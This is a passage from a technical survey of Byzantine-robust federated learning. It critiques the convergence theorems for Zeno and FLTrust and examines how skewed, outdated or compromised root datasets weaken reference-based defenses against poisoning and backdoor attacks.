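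### Weighting whole sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, studied a problem that looks more like a federation. A learner has a small reference dataset and many outside sources, each with its own distribution, and must decide how much weight to give each source. They measure a source by its discrepancy from the target, which is the largest gap, over all the models the learner could choose, between a model's loss on the source and its loss on the target:

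$$d(\mathcal D_i, \mathcal D_T) = \sup_h \left|\epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)\right|$$

Suppose the learner gives source $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$ and trains on the weighted data. Their Theorem 1 bounds the loss of the resulting model $\hat h$ on the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + 4\sum_i \alpha_i \mathcal R_i + 2\sum_i \alpha_i\, d(\mathcal D_i, \mathcal D_T) + 6M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

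Here $h^*$ is the best available model, $\mathcal R_i$ measures how easily the models can fit random noise in source $i$, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The third term penalizes trust in bad sources, and the last penalizes relying on too few sources.

The mirror-image federation shows the trade-off. Suppose each of the 100 clients holds 1,000 images, the loss is the error rate, and $\delta$ is 0.05. A perfect classifier is right on every honest image and wrong on every relabeled one, so the relabeled clients have discrepancy 1. With equal weights, the last term is only 0.028, but the third is 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If all the weight goes to the 40 honest clients, the third term vanishes and the last rises to 0.044. The theorem assumes nothing about how many sources are bad,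 since a source with zero weight does no harm.

The theorem takes the true discrepancies as given, but in practice the learner has to find out which sources are bad. Konstantinov and Lampert estimate the discrepancies from the reference dataset. This is hard with a large neural network, which may be able to classify all of an honest client's images correctly and all 100 reference images incorrectly, so that even the honest client would have a discrepancy near 1 if measured strictly. In their experiments, the method still beat both training on all the data and training on the reference data alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried.

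Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem is harder to apply to federated learning. A server could estimate the discrepancy from a client's gradients without seeing its data, but a malicious client can return the gradients an honest one would. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to ensure the computation is correct. Their theorem also assumes that each source's data come from one fixed distribution, while a malicious client can behave differently in every round.

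### Zeno's theorem

The theorem for Zeno deals with updates round by round. If $q$ of the $m$ workers are malicious and $\bar v$ is the average that remains after the server drops the $b$ lowest-scoring gradients, Xie and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb E[F(x-\gamma \bar v)] - F(x) \le -\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + \gamma\,\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}V + \frac{(L+\beta)\gamma^2 G}{2}$$

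The left side is the expected change in the true loss $F$ after one step with learning rate $\gamma$. The first term on the right is the progress gradient descent makes, and the others are the loss that noise can add. Here $V$ bounds the variance of an honest gradient, $G$ bounds its average squared length, $L$ bounds how fast gradients change, and $\beta$ sets the size penalty in the score.

The theorem has three premises about trust:

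- At least one worker is honest, and $b$ is at least $q$.
- The server's evaluation loss is unbiased, so on average it equals the true loss.
- The server draws its evaluation examples after the gradients arrive, and draws new ones in every round.

The theorem implies that, over many rounds, the average squared length of the gradient falls toward a floor of $2V(b-q+1)(m-q)/(m-b)^2$. For 20 workers with 8 malicious and $b = 8$, the floor is 0.17$V$. With 19 malicious and $b = 19$, it is 2$V$, so one honest worker is enough to do no worse than a noisy gradient from that worker. If only 8 workers are malicious but the server sets $b = 19$ as a precaution, the floor rises to 288$V$.

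The paper's second result covers workers with different data, and its floor includes the term $4bG/m$. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared length of the true gradient is at most $G$ whatever the server does, so the result guarantees nothing beyond the assumptions once $b$ reaches a quarter of the workers. In the experiments with different data, 8 or 12 of the 20 workers were faulty, so $b$ was well past that point.

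A federated server with a fixed root dataset cannot meet the third premise. It could draw four of its 100 examples after the updates arrive, but the average loss over such draws is the loss on those 100 examples, not the true loss. At best, the theorem would guarantee progress on the root dataset, which a model can fit perfectly while performing badly on other data. The attacker can also watch over many rounds how the server's choices change the model.

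### A gap in the proof

Even with fresh examples, the proof has a gap. When it replaces the evaluation loss with the true loss, it treats the chosen gradients as independent of the evaluation examples. Xie and colleagues argue that the malicious gradients are independent because the server draws the examples later. That is true when the gradients arrive, but the server then uses the examples to choose among them, so the chosen gradients' average score on those examples overstates how good they are.

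A small example shows that this matters. The model is a single number $x$, each example $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is $\frac12(x-z)^2$. The best model is $x = 0$. Two of the three workers are malicious, so $b = 2$ and the server keeps one gradient. It scores the gradients on a single fresh example, with a negligible size penalty.

The model starts at 0. The honest worker has plenty of data and proposes to stay there. One malicious worker sends a gradient that would move the model to +1, and the other sends one that would move it to −1. Whichever example the server draws, one of these moves cuts the loss on it from ½ to 0, so the server takes that move. The true loss rises from ½ to 1. The malicious workers propose +1 and −1 again in every later round, and the model always lands on one of the two. The squared gradient of the true loss therefore stays at 1. Under the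 theorem, it should fall to 2$V$, which is close to 0 for a worker with a lot of data.

Xie and colleagues remark that a single evaluation example is enough in theory, because the variance of the evaluation loss does not appear in the bound. The counterexample shows that the variance does matter, but a modest number of examples limits its effect. With 100 examples per round, their average is typically within about 0.1 of zero, so the malicious workers can hold the model only about that far from the best value. Because the server chooses among $m$ candidates, a corrected theorem would probably need a number of fresh examples that grows like $\log m$, as in the theory of verified data. Zeno did perform well in experiments with four examples, but the faulty workers in those tests did not try to exploit the server's choice among candidates.

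### FLTrust's theorem

Cao and colleagues prove a theorem about the distance between the model $w^t$ after $t$ rounds and the best model $w^*$. It covers the version of FLTrust in which the server and clients take one training step per round, so updates are negative gradients. It requires three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, so $\mu \le L$. The second is that the gradients do not have very heavy tails, so averages over the root dataset converge at a known rate. The third is that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution.

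The third assumption of FLTrust's theorem is that the root dataset is representative and the clients are homogeneous, so the theorem has no advantage over the proofs for Krum and the median on heterogeneous data. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) adapts the proof to clients with different data for its method, DiverseFL, which applies a separate criterion to each client.

Under these assumptions, and for any number of malicious clients, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

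$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and

$$1-\rho = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L$$

The terms $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the error of a gradient computed from the root dataset, and they shrink to zero as the dataset grows. If the contraction factor $1-\rho$ is below 1, the initial distance shrinks in every round and only the second term remains. Cao and colleagues conclude that, under this condition, the model ends up within $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$ of the best one.

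### The condition never holds

The first term of the contraction factor comes from a step in the proof that sets the learning rate to $\mu/(2L^2)$. At that rate, the last term, $2\alpha L$, equals $\mu/L$. Even with unlimited root data, so that $\Delta_2$ is zero, the factor is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + \frac{\mu}{L}$$

For $\mu = L$, the easiest case, this is 0.87 + 1 = 1.87. For $\mu = 0.1L$ it is 1.099, and for $\mu = 0.01L$ it is 1.01. It always exceeds 1, because the square root is at least $1 - \mu^2/(4L^2)$ and $\mu/L$ is larger than $\mu^2/(4L^2)$ for every $\mu$ up to $L$. So the theorem's convergence condition never holds.

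Other learning rates do not help either. The proof bounds the distance after one round by three terms:

$$\|w - \alpha\nabla F - w^*\| \;+\; 3\alpha\|g_0 - \nabla F\| \;+\; 2\alpha\|\nabla F\|$$

The first is the distance that would remain after an ordinary step of gradient descent. The second is the error of the reference gradient $g_0$. The third allows for the malicious clients. The only facts the proof uses about them are that their accepted updates are as long as $g_0$ and point less than 90 degrees away from it.

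An ordinary step has length $\alpha\|\nabla F\|$, so it can bring the model closer by at most that much. The third term adds twice that length, so at any learning rate the bound is larger than the distance at the start of the round, even with a sharper estimate of the first term.

The third term is the one to improve, and the proof bounds it loosely. If two vectors have the same length and the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the distance between them is at most √2 times their length, but the proof uses 2. The bound would still grow with √2, because √2 is more than 1.

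The formula breaks down in another way when $\rho$ is negative. For $t = 0$, it requires the initial distance to be no more than itself minus a positive number, which is impossible. The inequality for a single round is correct, but adding up the rounds gives the printed formula only when the factor is below 1. Cao and colleagues also summarize the theorem as showing that the distance is "bounded", but the theorem already assumes a limited parameter space in which no model is farther than $r\sqrt d$ from the best one, for some number $r$ and $d$ parameters.

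None of this means that FLTrust fails to converge. It means that the published theorem gives no reason to believe that it does.

### What a malicious client can do at a right angle

A better proof of the same claim is not possible, because the claim is false at the proof's own learning rate. Take the loss $\frac{L}{2}\|w\|^2$, which is a perfectly round bowl with its minimum at zero, and give the server a perfect reference. Suppose that all clients are malicious and all send the same update, whose cosine similarity with the reference is $c$. The server rescales it and applies it, and the squared distance from the minimum is multiplied by

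$$1 - 2\alpha L c + \alpha^2L^2$$

This is greater than 1 whenever $c < \alpha L/2$. For this bowl $\mu = L$, so the proof's learning rate gives $\alpha L = 0.5$, and any similarity between 0 and 0.25 moves the model farther from the minimum. At $c = 0.1$ the distance grows by about 7% a round, which makes it more than a thousand times larger after 100 rounds. The server accepts these updates because they all point slightly in the right direction.

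Suppose honest clients' updates match the reference exactly, so each honest client has a trust score of 1, while each malicious client has only 0.1. With 100 malicious clients and one honest client, the distance still grows, but with two honest clients it shrinks. It is therefore not surprising that FLTrust withstood attacks in tests with 60% or even 90% malicious clients. However, real honest updates agree less well with the reference, so they have less influence than in this example.

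The calculation also points to a repair, which is not in the paper. Suppose the server accepts only updates with a similarity of at least some threshold $c_0$, instead of any positive number, and uses its own reference when no client passes. Then the combined update also has a component of at least $c_0\|g_0\|$ along the reference. For any loss whose gradient satisfies the first assumption, a standard inequality gives

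$$F(w - \alpha g) \le F(w) - \alpha\langle\nabla F, g\rangle + \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\|g\|^2$$

With a perfect reference, the loss therefore falls in every round as long as $\alpha < 2c_0/L$. If $\alpha = c_0/L$, the gap to the best possible loss after each round is at most $1 - c_0^2\mu/L$ times the gap before it, no matter how many clients are malicious.

The guaranteed convergence is slow. With $c_0 = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.1L$, the factor is 0.999, so reducing the gap a thousandfold can take about 6,900 rounds. The threshold also excludes honest clients whose similarity falls below it. With a small learning rate, the loss is guaranteed to fall only while the reference gradient has an error smaller than $c_0$ times its own length.

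### A million parameters and a hundred examples

That last condition is demanding. In the theorem, the error of the reference depends on $\Delta_1$, given by

$$\Delta_1^2 = \frac{2\sigma_1^2}{|D_0|}\left(d\ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma_1$ describes how much the gradient of a single example varies in any one direction. With 100 examples and a million parameters, $\Delta_1$ is about 189$\sigma_1$. The proof allows the reference gradient an error of four times that at the best model, where the true gradient is zero. To bring $\Delta_1$ down to $\sigma_1$, the server would need about 3.6 million clean examples, and with that many it would hardly need the clients.

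The other error term, $\Delta_2$, is worse because it may be undefined. It contains the square root of a sum that includes $\frac12 d\log(|D_0|/d)$, which is negative when there are fewer examples than parameters. With the same 100 examples and million parameters, the whole sum is negative unless one of the smoothness constants is at least about 5.6 times the corresponding noise constant. The lemmas behind the theorem also require $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to stay below certain limits, but the theorem doesn't state these conditions.

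The dependence on $d$ comes from reusing the root dataset. After the first round, the model depends on those 100 examples, and so does everything the clients compute from it. Because the proof cannot treat the examples as a fresh sample, it bounds the error for all possible models and in all directions at once. This technique comes from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, where malicious machines create the same kind of dependence between rounds.

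If the server used new root examples each round, its reference would only need to be accurate in the directions that the clients actually sent. With 100 new labeled examples per round, 100 clients and a 5% chance of failure, the tail bound from the proof gives an error of about 0.4$\sigma_1$ in each of those directions at the best model, however many parameters there are. The trusted data would again be used only to check candidates, here supplied by the clients. But a training run of 2,000 rounds would need 200,000 labeled examples.

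The bound for a fixed dataset is probably far too pessimistic, because it allows the gradient to vary equally in all $d$ directions. If a neural network's gradients vary mostly in a few directions, the real error is much smaller. The theorem does not use this concentration, which would have to be measured for each model.

### Theorems and test results

The experiments with FLTrust did not depend on the theorem. Cao and colleagues trained neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex, and in most of their tests the clients' data had different distributions, so the first and third assumptions did not hold. The low error rates they measured are evidence about the models, datasets and attacks they tested, and the theorem does not extend that evidence to untested attacks.

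Other proofs achieve generality by restricting the attacker. In *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020), the server also uses its own dataset to weight workers. The paper proves convergence for strongly convex losses with any number of malicious workers, but only for "multiplicative noise" attackers, who send the correct gradient multiplied by a random factor. The proof does not cover an attacker who picks a direction at right angles to the reference.

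For FLTrust, only two statements hold against every attacker, and they concern the length and direction of the combined update. In the example with a round, bowl-shaped loss, both hold in every round while the model moves steadily away from the minimum. An operator who wants a stronger guarantee has to rely on tests.

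## When the reference does not represent the clients

In most of the 2021 tests of FLTrust, the root dataset was a random sample of the clients' pooled data. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) point out in *KeTS* that privacy constraints keep a real server from drawing such a sample, so it has to find its examples elsewhere. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which asks its employees to type on its Android keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Employees of a technology company probably don't write like the keyboard's users as a whole.

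### Four ways to be unrepresentative

Suppose the clients' data fall into groups, such as classes, dialects or types of camera. Let $\pi_k$ be group $k$'s share of the clients' pooled data, $\rho_k$ its share of the root dataset, and $F_k$ the model's loss on it. The gradient of the clients' overall loss is $\sum_k \pi_k \nabla F_k$, but the server computes $\sum_k \rho_k \nabla F_k$. Apart from the random error of a small sample, its reference is therefore off by

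$$\sum_k (\rho_k - \pi_k)\,\nabla F_k$$

A root dataset is representative if this sum stays close to zero throughout training. It can fail to be representative in four ways:

- The class proportions are wrong, for example because the root dataset has too many pictures of one digit.
- A subgroup of clients is missing, such as the speakers of a dialect, so $\rho_k$ is zero for data that some clients hold in quantity.
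- A kind of input is missing, such as photographs taken in fog, which may be rare for every client.
- The clients' data have changed since someone collected the root dataset, so the shares $\pi_k$ have moved and the $\rho_k$ have not.

Most of the experiments concern class proportions. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) explains that researchers studying heterogeneous clients usually divide classes and amounts of data unevenly among clients because differences in features or data quality are hard to simulate unless a dataset comes with a natural partition.

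### Wrong class proportions

Cao and colleagues drew a chosen share of the 100 root examples from one class and the rest at random from the other classes. They call this share the bias probability. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a balanced root dataset, while 0.6 gives about 60 images of one digit and four or five of each other digit.

In the table, the first number in each cell is FLTrust's error rate without an attack, and the second is its highest error rate under the four untargeted attacks when 20% of the clients are malicious.

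| Dataset | Balanced | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 |
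| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

FLTrust coped with a moderate skew in the reference data. At a bias probability of 0.4, its error under attack had risen by at most 0.07 on any dataset. At higher bias probabilities, it often lost its robustness, while its accuracy without an attack barely changed. On MNIST-0.1, where all clients have similar data, the error at a bias probability of 0.6 was 0.05 without an attack, but the Krum attack, which was not designed against FLTrust, raised it to 0.89, about as bad as guessing. At 0.8, malicious clients who only relabeled their images raised the error to 0.78, although the model was still 95% accurate without an attack.

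An operator who trained such a model without an attack and tested it would find nothing wrong. CIFAR-10 at 0.8 is less dangerous in this respect because training failed even without an attack, which the operator would notice.

Much of this happens because FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores when it averages the updates, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose 80 honest clients each have a trust score of 0.5 and 20 malicious clients each have 0.1. The malicious clients then have 2 of the 42 units of weight, or about 5%. With a skewed root dataset, the honest clients' scores might fall to 0.05, which raises the malicious share to 2 of 6 units, or about 33%. Without malicious clients, the same fall would cancel in the division, so a server could detect it by recording the scores but not from the model's accuracy.

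This also suggests that normal accuracy is least informative when the clients are alike, because their scores then rise and fall together. The results with the most extreme root dataset, which contained images of only one digit, fit this explanation. Without an attack, the error was 0.34 on MNIST-0.1 and 0.80 on MNIST-0.5, where the clients differ and a skewed reference favors some of them over others. But the explanation does not account for the results at 0.6, where FLTrust withstood the attacks on MNIST-0.5 and failed on MNIST-0.1. The point at which FLTrust fails therefore probably depends on details of the data and the attack.

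In 2026, Mouri and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Purchase dataset, using their own attack with 20% malicious clients. The last column shows the accuracy without an attack minus the loss.

| Bias probability | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Points lost to XFED | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91 | 8.83 | 65.08 |
| 0.3 | 71.52 | 9.95 | 61.57 |
| 0.5 | 68.50 | 10.25 | 58.25 |
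| 0.7 | 61.90 | 14.82 | 47.08 |
| 0.9 | 60.22 | 17.11 | 43.11 |

Here accuracy fell both with and without an attack, but it did not collapse suddenly. The accuracy lost to the attack roughly doubled between the first row of the table and the last. But XFED is not tailored to FLTrust, and on MNIST the adaptive attack did the most damage at a bias probability of 0.8. A better-informed attacker might therefore cause larger losses than those in the table.

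Purchase has 100 classes, so a balanced root dataset would have a bias probability of 0.01. Even in the first row, one class has ten times that share. At 0.9, only ten examples are left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 of them have no examples. The model still classified 60% of the test data correctly without an attack, so it must have learned many classes that the root dataset lacked. It could do so because the clients' data were evenly distributed, so every client's update contained information about all the classes. This would be much harder if only a few clients had the missing classes.

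### What a hundred random examples leave out

A small sample can miss a subgroup even when the server samples at random. If a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of the data, $n$ random examples include none of it with probability $(1-s)^n$. For $s = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this probability is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example from this subgroup, the server needs a sample of 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05.

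A server can learn very little about a subgroup from one example. To have a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples of a 1% subgroup, it needs to draw nearly 1,600 samples. For a 0.1% subgroup, it needs 2,995 samples to have the same chance of finding even one example.

There are usually several such subgroups. If 20 of them each make up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 examples misses about seven on average. A sample of 299 has only about a 36% chance of including all 20, and the server would need about 600 examples to raise that to 95%. These figures assume a random sample of the clients' data, which the server cannot draw. Examples collected from employees can miss a subgroup no matter how many the server collects.

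### Honest clients with unusual data

An honest client may get a low or zero trust score if its data come from a subgroup missing from the root dataset. The model then learns less from that client, even though it has had the least training on that kind of data.

Adding the subgroup to the root dataset in the right proportion can still leave it underweighted. Suppose 90% of the clients belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and the two groups' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. A perfect reference is then 0.9 times the majority's gradient plus 0.1 times the minority's. Each majority client gets 9 times the trust score of a minority client, and there are 9 times as many majority clients, so the minority gets 1/82 of the total weight, or 1.2% instead of 10%. In this simplified case, a group's influence is proportional to the square of its size.

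Real groups have more in common. People who speak a dialect still use mostly the same words as everyone else. If the cosine similarity between the majority and minority gradients is 0.5, the minority gets 6.0% of the weight with the perfect reference and 5.3% with one that leaves the minority out. Including the minority makes little difference because a reference for the whole population mostly reflects the majority. If the gradients conflict somewhat, with a similarity of −0.2, the minority gets no weight even with the perfect reference.

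Rescaling adds to the problem. Late in training, the model fits the majority's data well, so the majority's updates are short, while those of a neglected group are still long. If the 10 minority clients send updates of length 10 and the 90 others send updates of length 1, the minority's updates account for 100 of the 190 units of total length in plain averaging, which pulls the model back toward the neglected group. FLTrust shortens them to the length of the reference, because it has no way to distinguish a long honest update from an attacker's.

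Gangwal and colleagues trained models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and divided each class unevenly among the clients. They compared FLTrust and three outlier rules with their own defense, KeTS, which judges a client by how consistent its updates are from round to round. Averaged over six attacks, KeTS beat the best of the older defenses by more than 24% on MNIST and more than 14% on Fashion-MNIST. Gangwal and colleagues attribute FLTrust's poor results to honest clients whose data differ so much from the root dataset that the server often mistakes their updates for outliers.

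The results support this explanation less strongly than they support the superiority of KeTS. Gangwal and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how many honest clients FLTrust rejected. FLTrust's accuracy also stayed about the same when they made the clients' data more or less alike. If unusual clients were the main problem, accuracy should have improved as the data became more similar.

Short training may explain part of the gap. Gangwal and colleagues trained for only 50 rounds, and even plain averaging without an attack reached 83.77% on MNIST. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that FLTrust learns slowly even when the clients' data are evenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and no attack, FLTrust needed 84 rounds to reach 60% accuracy, while averaging needed 16. After 200 rounds, its best accuracy was 76.7%, compared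 with 91.7% for averaging.

The same paper tests another method, Grad-BANT, which also weights clients by how well their gradients agree with one computed on trusted data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when the data became very uneven, and it fell further when there was an attack:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.910 | 0.842 |
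| Relabeled data | 60% | 0.862 | 0.742 |
| Reversed gradients | 60% | 0.878 | 0.753 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 70% | 0.827 | 0.669 |

Uneven data lowered performance by 7 points without an attack and by 12 to 16 points with one. Grad-BANT still did far better than would be expected of a rule that needs an honest majority, given the share of malicious clients, so uneven data weakens this kind of defense but does not necessarily break it.

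These are average accuracies, so they show little about which groups lose accuracy. If the model failed completely on a 1% subgroup, overall accuracy would fall by at most one point. Researchers have studied the effect on minorities mainly for outlier rules. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that such rules may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found serious unfairness toward minority data when the server used the coordinate-wise median, but it did not test FLTrust.

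*FedPCA* (2025) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Clients with rare data and clients with mislabeled data both have higher loss than ordinary clients, so giving high-loss clients more weight amplifies the labeling errors, while giving them less weight neglects the rare data. Excluding clients can also cost them money. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that reward schemes may punish honest clients that do not conform. This could easily happen if a server used trust scores to decide payments.

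### Backdoors on inputs the root data lack

Attackers can also hide backdoors in rare inputs. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which teach the model a wrong label for inputs from the tail of the distribution. A set of examples is a *p*-edge-case set if each input has a probability of at most $p$, where $p$ is small but not zero. For example, malicious clients training a vehicle classifier might label three-wheeled delivery vans as bicycles. If such vans make up 0.1% of the data, 100 random root examples have a 90% chance of including none.

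In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious clients train normally on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples, so most of each update is the same as an honest client's. Suppose an honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the reference, and a malicious one adds a backdoor component half as long as its honest part and at right angles to both that part and the reference. The malicious update's similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.45$, so FLTrust gives it a trust score only about a tenth lower than the honest update's.

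If 20 of 100 clients do this, they get 18% of the weight and move the model in the backdoor's direction by about 8% of the reference's length each round. When few honest clients have such inputs, few updates push the model back, and those updates may also get a low weight because they correct the model on data that the root dataset lacks.

The calculation shows that FLTrust lets such updates through, but not that the backdoor would work. Cao and colleagues' backdoor tests are somewhat encouraging. The trigger worked on at most 3% of the test examples when the root dataset was representative, and on at most 6% when its bias probability was up to 0.8. Images with the trigger were not in the root dataset either, so an attacker needs more than an input the server has never seen.

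However, that attack is probably easier to stop than an edge-case backdoor, for two reasons. It relies on enlarged updates, which rescaling undoes. Its trigger also appears on ordinary images, and the honest clients and the server have many similar images with the correct label, so their updates counteract the backdoor. They would have few such images for an edge-case backdoor. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, used the same kind of attack as Cao and colleagues when they tested FLTrust, so their experiments do not show whether an edge-case backdoor would be stopped either.

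### A reference that goes out of date

A representative root dataset can become unrepresentative as the clients' data changes. People type new words, hospitals buy new scanners and customers buy different things in winter. If a new kind of data appears after the server collects its root dataset and grows to 1% of the clients' data, the root dataset contains none of it, whether it has 100 examples or a million. The first clients to have the new data look unusual to the server, although they have the information that the model most needs.

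The reference can also become less useful because the server uses the same examples in every round. A model with many parameters can learn to classify 100 examples almost perfectly. The reference update then becomes very short, and its direction depends on the few root examples that the model still fits poorly. FLTrust never moves the model farther in a round than the length of the reference update, so learning slows even if the clients' data could still improve the model a lot.

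A server can watch for this mismatch by tracking the typical trust score and the length of the reference over time. But trust scores can also fall because malicious clients have joined or because the model has memorized the root dataset, and the scores alone do not distinguish these causes. Regularly replacing some root examples is simpler. Replacing a hundred a month takes only 1,200 new examples a year, though each new batch gives someone another chance to tamper with the root dataset.

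### More root data

Gangwal and colleagues found that FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST improved with more root data and matched that of KeTS once the root dataset had over 2,000 examples, more than three times what a client had on average. They consider a root dataset of that size infeasible for a server that cannot use the clients' data. Cao and colleagues had found 100 examples sufficient on MNIST-0.5, so the size needed evidently depends on the model, the length of training and how much the clients differ.

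A server can also stratify its data, which means collecting a fixed number of examples from each known group instead of sampling at random. To get ten examples of a 1% subgroup, it then has to collect only those ten instead of nearly 1,600. To keep the proportions right, the server can give examples from small groups less weight when it computes the reference. Stratifying by class is easy, but it is not always enough. Gangwal and colleagues put equal numbers from each class in FLTrust's root dataset, and FLTrust still did badly with 100 examples. Stratifying also works only for groups that the server knows about.

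*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests BR-DRAG, another defense that uses a root dataset, on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. With three classes missing from its root dataset, BR-DRAG still outperformed FLTrust with an unbiased one, which shows that a reference-based defense can tolerate some gaps. But failing completely on three of the 100 classes would lower overall accuracy by at most three points, so the test would hardly reveal whether the model had learned them. The root datasets had 2,000 to 6,000 images, far more than the hundred that made FLTrust attractive.

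### Several references

A single reference mostly reflects the majority, however large the root dataset is. Rassou and Gonzalez therefore give each group of similar clients its own root dataset. A local server, which they call a fog node, runs FLTrust within each group. A central server then combines the groups' results, in the simplest version by plain averaging. They argue that clients in one region often have similar data. For example, keyboard users in Wisconsin may write more like each other than like users in Alabama.

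They tested this with 100 clients in ten groups, one for each class that was most common in the clients' data. The results depended on the task:

- On CIFAR-10, all three versions of FoggyTrust beat FLTrust under every attack except relabeling, and under the Krum and Trim attacks the improvement was over 50%. But Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the high accuracy that Cao and colleagues had reported for FLTrust on this dataset.
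- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each method won in some settings, and the differences on Fashion-MNIST were small enough that they could partly be noise.
- On photographs from camera traps in three African landscapes, the Trim attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 0.638 to 0.430 and FoggyTrust's from 0.646 to 0.603.

In a run of only 200 rounds on the camera-trap photographs, plain averaging did better than both defenses, with no attack and under the attacks tested. A reference that fits the clients badly can thus do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop.

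The gains on CIFAR-10 may also come from the larger amount of trusted data. FoggyTrust gave each of the ten groups 100 root examples, or 1,000 in total, ten times FLTrust's usual number. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 0.963 to 0.788. Comparing FoggyTrust with FLTrust given 1,000 examples would show how much of the benefit comes from the grouping.

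The groups also need protection from attackers. In the experiments, the researchers knew which class dominated each client's data and grouped the clients accordingly. A real server would have to rely on something like location, which malicious clients may be able to fake. If they all joined one of the ten groups, they could control its result. FLTrust's rescaling would limit the length of that result, and averaging across groups would dilute it. But if that group were the main source of a rare class, the attackers would control most of what the model learned about that class.

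A server could avoid assigning clients to groups by accepting any update that agrees with at least one of its references. This would let in more updates from unusual clients, but also more from attackers. A random update has a positive similarity with a single reference half of the time. With ten references at right angles to each other, it has a positive similarity with at least one of them 1,023 times out of 1,024.

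### If the server had better data

All these remedies require the server to collect more and better data, and a server that could collect fully representative data would have less need of federated learning. But a sample that covers the important groups may well be too small to train a good model, as the 100 root examples in the FLTrust tests were. Even 1,600 examples, enough to include ten from a 1% subgroup, are a small fraction of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

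The objection is harder to answer when the clients have data that the server cannot get, which is often the reason for using federated learning. If one hospital in a federation treats a rare disease, the other members want to learn from its scans, but the server's operator is unlikely to have any. The reference is then least useful for judging that hospital's updates, which contribute the most. The operator can ask the hospital for a few checked scans, but then it has to trust the hospital, and the root dataset no longer comes from the server alone.

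## When the reference or the server is compromised

The references in the previous section were all bad by accident. An attacker who can alter the root dataset or take over the server can do more damage with less effort, because the reference is the server's only basis for judging clients.

The defenses assume that neither the reference data nor the server is compromised. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) assume an honest server with a trustworthy dataset, either because it held the data before training began or because a trusted client temporarily acts as the server. Their method then needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. Cao and colleagues, who make the same assumptions, concede that "FLTrust may not be robust against poisoned root dataset." They mention that a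 provider might collect poisoned examples from the Internet or that an insider might plant them. Their tests vary the size and class balance of the root dataset, but not its cleanliness.

### A reversed reference

Take the four clients from the earlier example and suppose that an attacker reverses the reference, from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). Every cosine similarity changes sign:

| Client's update | Trust score, true reference | Trust score, reversed reference |
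|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.2), honest | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.8), honest | 0.60 | 0 |
| (−10, 0), malicious | 0 | 1 |
| (28, 96), malicious | 0.28 | 0 |

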